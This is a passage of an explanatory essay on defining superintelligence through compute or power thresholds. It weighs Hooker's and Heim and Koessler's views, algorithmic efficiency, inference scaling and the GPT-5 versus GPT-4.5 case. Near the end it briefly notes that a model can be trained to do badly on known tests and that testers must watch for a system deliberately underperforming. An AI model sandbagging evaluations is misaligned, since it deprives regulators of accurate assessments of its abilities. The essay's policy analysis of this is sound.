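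Suppose each condition, used alone, wrongly includes 20% of ordinary systems and wrongly excludes 20% of superintelligences, and that these errors are independent. A definition that requires all three conditions would wrongly include 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of ordinary systems, but it would miss 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 48.8%, of superintelligences. A definition that requires only one condition would wrongly include 48.8% of ordinary systems and miss 0.8% of superintelligences. Requiring any two would bring both error rates to 10.4%, but the human brain in the table would then qualify, because it has enough synapses to meet the parameter condition and also meets the sensory one. In practice the errors would overlap, since very large models tend to need a lot of power.

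Joining the criteria with "and" also makes the definition easy to evade, because a developer could escape it by unplugging the taste sensor. "Or" is therefore better for a duty to register, where a wrong inclusion means some extra paperwork. A ban needs few wrong inclusions, which favours "and", but it would achieve little if developers could escape it so easily.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests three more checks for any threshold: when people can first determine the quantity, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. Of the three sample conditions, power draw does best on these checks and sensory integration does worst, since nobody can test for it until the system exists. The California report also warns, citing an earlier AI rule in New York, that a policy may have little effect if each company decides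 for itself whether the policy applies to it.

### How a threshold ages

The results start to change with next year's hardware. The largest data centre was only 5% short of a gigawatt in September 2026, so each new gigawatt site would be another false positive if the definition joins its criteria with "or".

Thresholds in training compute age mainly because researchers find better algorithms and data, and then need less compute for the same result. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of g every year, the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls from C to

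C / g^t

after t years. Starting from 10^25 FLOP, the formula gives:

| g | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 7.0 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^22 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^21 |

Published estimates of g cover most of this range. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the compute needed to match a well-known image classifier from 2012 had halved every 16 months, which makes g about 1.7. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That makes g about 2.8 (1.8 to 5.3).

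These differences matter a lot after a few years. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take 20 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. After five years of progress at g = 3, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 30 days, and at g = 6, in less than a day. g also depends on the ability being measured. On Li's test of obscure facts, for instance, newer models did hardly any better than older ones of the same size.

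A fixed threshold also covers more models as more developers can afford to pass it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with the number of new models above each threshold rising every year. So a regulator could have far more models to supervise and still miss small ones as capable as the models that worried people when the law passed.

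Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain why it may be unclear whether to raise or lower a threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, so that it keeps covering models with the same abilities. But they also let startups and academics train models that the lower threshold would cover, and the cost of supervising them all is a reason to raise it. Regulators might also raise it if they learned that the models it covers are harmless, or if society became better at coping with them.

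Cheaper chips let more people afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, but they don't change what such a model can do. EU law requires the Commission to consider "increased hardware efficiency" when it updates its threshold. Heim and Koessler suspect this wording reflects a misunderstanding.

Any threshold in chips or watts will miss some models. In *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects the best models' abilities to become widely available in less than a year, partly because open models that run on a personal computer are not far behind.

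### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

For years, the best language models were usually the ones trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which used GPT-4 as its example of a current model, relied on this pattern to defend compute thresholds. GPT-5 broke the pattern in August 2025. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that trend.

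Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet outperformed it on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. The exact amounts are uncertain, but a training-compute threshold set between the two models would have included GPT-4.5 and excluded GPT-5, the stronger model.

The explanation is how OpenAI divided training between two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Post-training then improves its behaviour and skills, for example by rewarding it for solving problems. Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to train "reasoning models" that made extra post-training much more useful. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, these methods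 let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new post-training gives the same performance as spending $200 million and $2 million with the old methods.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, experiments and data, and its competitors were close behind. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, so size and quality may rise together again. Even then, a rule based on compute would need exceptions.

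The comparison also depends on what "training compute" includes. Epoch AI counts only the final training run. If it also counted experiments, GPT-5 would probably have the higher total, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A large model can generate training data for a small one, and it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one.

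Rules for measuring compute can also go out of date. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because later fine-tuning usually added only about 1%. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would grow from 1% of pre-training to 100% in eight months. However, Heim and Koessler also suggested a roughly tenfold safety margin for better post-training, which by Epoch AI's estimate would have been about enough for GPT-5.

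### Computing at the time of use

Computation at the time of use, which training thresholds ignore, weakens the link between training compute and ability further. If a model makes repeated attempts at a problem, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it within 100 attempts and a 99.3% chance within 500. Repeated attempts are very useful in mathematics, where a proof assistant can identify a valid proof. They are less useful when nobody can tell the right answer from the wrong ones, and useless if the model has no chance of solving the problem.

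*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) also predicts limits to inference scaling. Giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual computation might waste most of it, because getting past each plateau takes substantial research. But even gains well short of 100,000-fold could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as some above it.

Ansari adds that software around the model can increase its ability by supplying tools, memory and repeated turns. He calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". That is too strong if it means training compute no longer matters, but Astra's two very different ARC-AGI-3 scores, from the same training, support the weaker claim that training compute alone does not determine capability.

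If a definition added training and inference compute together, the total would depend on how people use the model, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* points out. An unchanged model could cross the threshold because a customer gave it a harder problem. The developer also couldn't calculate the total in advance, which would remove one of the main advantages of compute thresholds.

### The case against compute thresholds

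Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the compute thresholds then in use "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". None of the policies that used them included a justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. No deployed model had exceeded 10^26, so the American threshold addressed future risks, while known harms such as toxic text and leaks of private training data occurred in much smaller models. Hooker also argues that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place.

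As evidence that size is a poor guide, she notes that Google used 16,000 processor cores to classify cats in 2012, and that a year later another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. This is a good argument against counting machines but a weaker one against counting FLOP, because the graphics chips may have performed just as many operations.

Hooker's comparison of scores on a public leaderboard is more relevant. It shows a growing number of models with over 13 billion parameters scoring below the best model under that size. But it sorts models by parameters, and a small model may have had much longer training, which a compute threshold would count. In one of her examples, though, the smaller model also used less training compute. Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, whose developers reported training it on 3.5 trillion tokens. By C = 6ND, Falcon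 used about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and Llama, trained on 15 trillion tokens, used about a fifth of that.

Two of the other small models Hooker praises, Command R and Aya, came from Cohere, where she ran a research lab. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* makes similar recommendations to policymakers. The company benefits if people believe that smaller models can compete, though anyone can check the public leaderboard.

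Bommasani and colleagues reach a milder conclusion, that training compute "should not be used alone". They accept that developers can estimate it early and that the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it, but they raise five objections. Models for different modalities need very different amounts of compute, and better algorithms would force frequent updates. Training compute also doesn't show how widely people will use a model or for what. Finally, computing is shifting towards the time of use, and distillation and synthetic data are difficult to account for.

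They are also wary of thresholds based on company size. A headcount rule could miss Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which may count as small, but cover a huge firm in another industry that was only trying AI out. They prefer a threshold that matches the law's purpose. For a law against misuse, it might be based on how well a model performs dangerous tasks, and for a law about widespread disruption, on the number of users. Even so, California's SB 53, signed three months later, includes a revenue test.

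### A filter before the tests

Heim and Koessler think Hooker misunderstands the purpose of compute thresholds. They want to use compute to select models for closer scrutiny, then use evaluations and risk assessments to help decide what a developer must do about each one. They grant that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, but say it is suitable as a first filter because it is easy to measure and available before training.

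They rate the possible measures on several qualities. Part of their comparison looks like this:

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Known before development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes |
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |

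These ratings are first-pass judgements, not measurements. Some look generous. For example, parameter counts are rated "high" for how easily outsiders can verify them, but most leading companies don't publish them. The overall pattern is still plausible. Of the three measures, the one most closely related to risk is the only one that isn't available early. It is also the easiest to cheat, since a developer can train a model to do badly on a known test.

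A proxy such as compute can be too inaccurate to define superintelligence but still useful for choosing which models to test. As a rough calculation, suppose compute and ability both follow bell curves and have a strong correlation of 0.8. Only about 56% of the models in the top tenth by compute would also be in the top tenth by ability, so a definition based on compute would be wrong about almost half the models it included. But if a regulator tested the top 30% by compute, the sample would contain about 91% of the models in the top tenth by ability, and the tests could rule out the others.

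The remaining 9% are the main difficulty for Heim and Koessler's approach. Evaluations can correct the filter when it wrongly includes a model, but not when it misses one, because nobody evaluates the models it misses. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models but require more tests, and the forecast of 165 models above the current threshold of 10^25 FLOP suggests that regulators may already struggle to test them all.

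Hooker and her critics agree that a compute figure alone shouldn't decide how dangerous a model is. They disagree mainly about how often a dangerous model will fall below the threshold. Since 2024, computing done when a model is used, rather than when it is trained, has probably strengthened Hooker's side.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

An engineering definition would be easier to defend if intelligence were a single quantity that rose with resources. In *Three Observations*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, claims something close to this. He writes that a model's intelligence is roughly "the log of the resources used to train and run it", chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. As a formula, with k as a constant:

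I = k · log₁₀ R

Each tenfold increase in resources R would then add the same amount of intelligence I. If the formula were exact and everyone agreed on k, every intelligence threshold would correspond to a resource threshold, and the engineering and capability definitions would classify the same systems as superintelligent.

Even so, the formula wouldn't support the sample definition, because R combines several resources and says nothing about smell. It also needs a correction for better algorithms. If efficiency improves by a factor of g a year, then after t years:

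I = k · (log₁₀ R + t · log₁₀ g)

At g = 3, each year of progress adds as much intelligence as tripling the resources, so a fixed threshold in R corresponds to a higher level of intelligence every year.

An essay in Notes from the Circus objects that nobody has shown that intelligence is a quantity. It relies on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued that the amounts of a true quantity add up, as lengths do. Many useful scales only rank things. On the Mohs hardness scale, corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. Altman's claim that each tenfold increase adds the same amount of intelligence makes sense only if equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts.

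The strongest evidence that intelligence is a single quantity comes from people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that children who scored high on one mental test usually scored high on the others, and he attributed this to one underlying factor. The pattern has held up for more than a century. But in 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that it would also appear without a common factor if separate abilities helped one another develop. Neither explanation necessarily applies to machines, whose abilities develop differently.

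The Legg-Hutter score doesn't resolve the problem, because it weights tasks by program length, which depends on the programming language. Suppose task A takes 1 bit to describe in one language and task B takes 5, giving them weights of 1/2 and 1/32, while in another language the lengths are reversed. An agent that can do only task A scores higher than one that can do only task B under the first language, and lower under the second. In 2015 Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, one of the score's inventors, showed that with an unfortunate choice of language the theoretically best agent can score close to the minimum.

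Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a similar argument about ordinary tests in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them. Suppose an AI system scores 90 in mathematics and 20 in physical tasks, while a person scores 50 and 70. With equal weights, the person's average is higher, 60 to 55. If mathematics counts double, the system's is higher, about 67 to 57.

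They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with failures that few people would show. An image classifier may recognise thousands of objects and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. In their view, such an error doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions prove that people lack it. For the same reason, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show broad ability. They would drop the sequence from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence.

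*Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that superintelligence is possible even though intelligence isn't a single quantity, just as humans are far ahead of chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity. This argument works as long as the gap is wide enough. A machine that beats people at every task comes out ahead under any positive weighting of the tasks, so nobody has to agree on the weights. Definitions that require better performance in "virtually all" domains use this idea, though people can still disagree about how to divide up the domains and how many exceptions to allow.

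Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as human minds and machines have different designs. Even if they are wrong about how long that lasts, their argument is a serious problem for a threshold in FLOP or watts, because one number can't describe a pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Two developers could each use 10^26 FLOP to train a model, one on software and the other on protein sequences, and get models with very few abilities in common.

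### Why a correlation is not a definition

Height and age correlate closely in children, so a cinema doorman could sensibly ask shorter customers for proof of age. But defining an adult as anyone over 165 centimetres would exclude some adults and include some 12-year-olds, and a child could meet the definition by wearing platform shoes. The doorman would still need to see an identity card to know whether a customer was an adult.

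To discover that size correlates with ability, researchers had to measure ability separately, with exams, games or real work. If "intelligent" meant "large", there would have been no correlation to discover, and GPT-5 couldn't have been better at coding than an earlier model while using less training compute.

Past correlations between spending and performance also reflect other work that developers did to improve their models. They rarely spent $100 million on training without also collecting good data and fixing bugs. If a valuable label or an expensive duty depended on spending alone, some developers would spend more without improving their models, and others would look for ways to improve them while spending less. Hooker cites this problem as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

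### Repairs

Regulators can revise a threshold on a schedule. The EU lets the Commission change its compute threshold without passing a new act, and Heim and Koessler recommend considering an update at least every couple of months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which argues for a mechanism to pause AI development worldwide, suggests that an expert panel use broad capability tests to choose the new figure. For example, if a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP matched the scores of older models trained with 10^25, the panel could lower the threshold by a factor of five. Because such tests may miss some dangers, the paper recommends keeping a large safety margin.

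A threshold can also move automatically. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. Training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate such a threshold would rise from 10^25 to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP in three years. At g = 3, the abilities that once took 10^25 FLOP would then take 3.7 × 10^23, about 1,700 times less than the new threshold. A moving threshold suits a regulator who wants to watch the newest models, but would be a poor way to control a particular dangerous ability.

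Hooker would instead have the law cover a fixed percentage of each year's models. If 1,000 models came out and the law covered the top 5%, regulators would have 50 to examine. If developers then released 1,000 more models, all of them tiny, regulators would have 100 to examine, even though nobody had built another large model.

Another option is to combine measures. Hooker proposes an index of several measures, and Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with capability tests or with the number of users. The EU has a scientific panel that can alert the Commission to a risky model below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to allow for replacing the measure as well as changing its threshold.

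Heim and Koessler also considered "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better algorithms. If raw compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. This would fix the ageing problem in principle, but someone has to choose a test of efficiency, and nobody knows the result until the model exists. They advise regulators not to use effective compute yet.

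The most promising repair for the sample definition is to let an engineering criterion trigger a capability test:

> A developer must submit an AI system for testing if the developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it or runs it at a site that draws at least 1 gigawatt. The system is a superintelligence if it outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all cognitive tasks.

This gives the right verdicts on the seven systems in the table, provided the tests work. The random network would go for testing and fail. If the efficient ASI trained for 90 days on 100 megawatts of H100s at 40% of full speed, it would use about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so its developer would have to submit it, and it would pass. But the regulator would also have to test 78,000 customised chatbots from the gigawatt site. The drafter could avoid this by dropping the power trigger, which catches no superintelligence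 in the table that the compute trigger misses.

The new definition wouldn't require a developer to submit a superintelligence trained in 90 days on a 4-megawatt site with the same chips, because the training would use only about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The regulator therefore also needs the power to test systems below the threshold. The tests have to be feasible, which rules out hiring 20,000 experts for ten years. Testers would instead have to choose a sample of tasks, specify the harness and the budget for each attempt, and look for signs that the system was deliberately underperforming.
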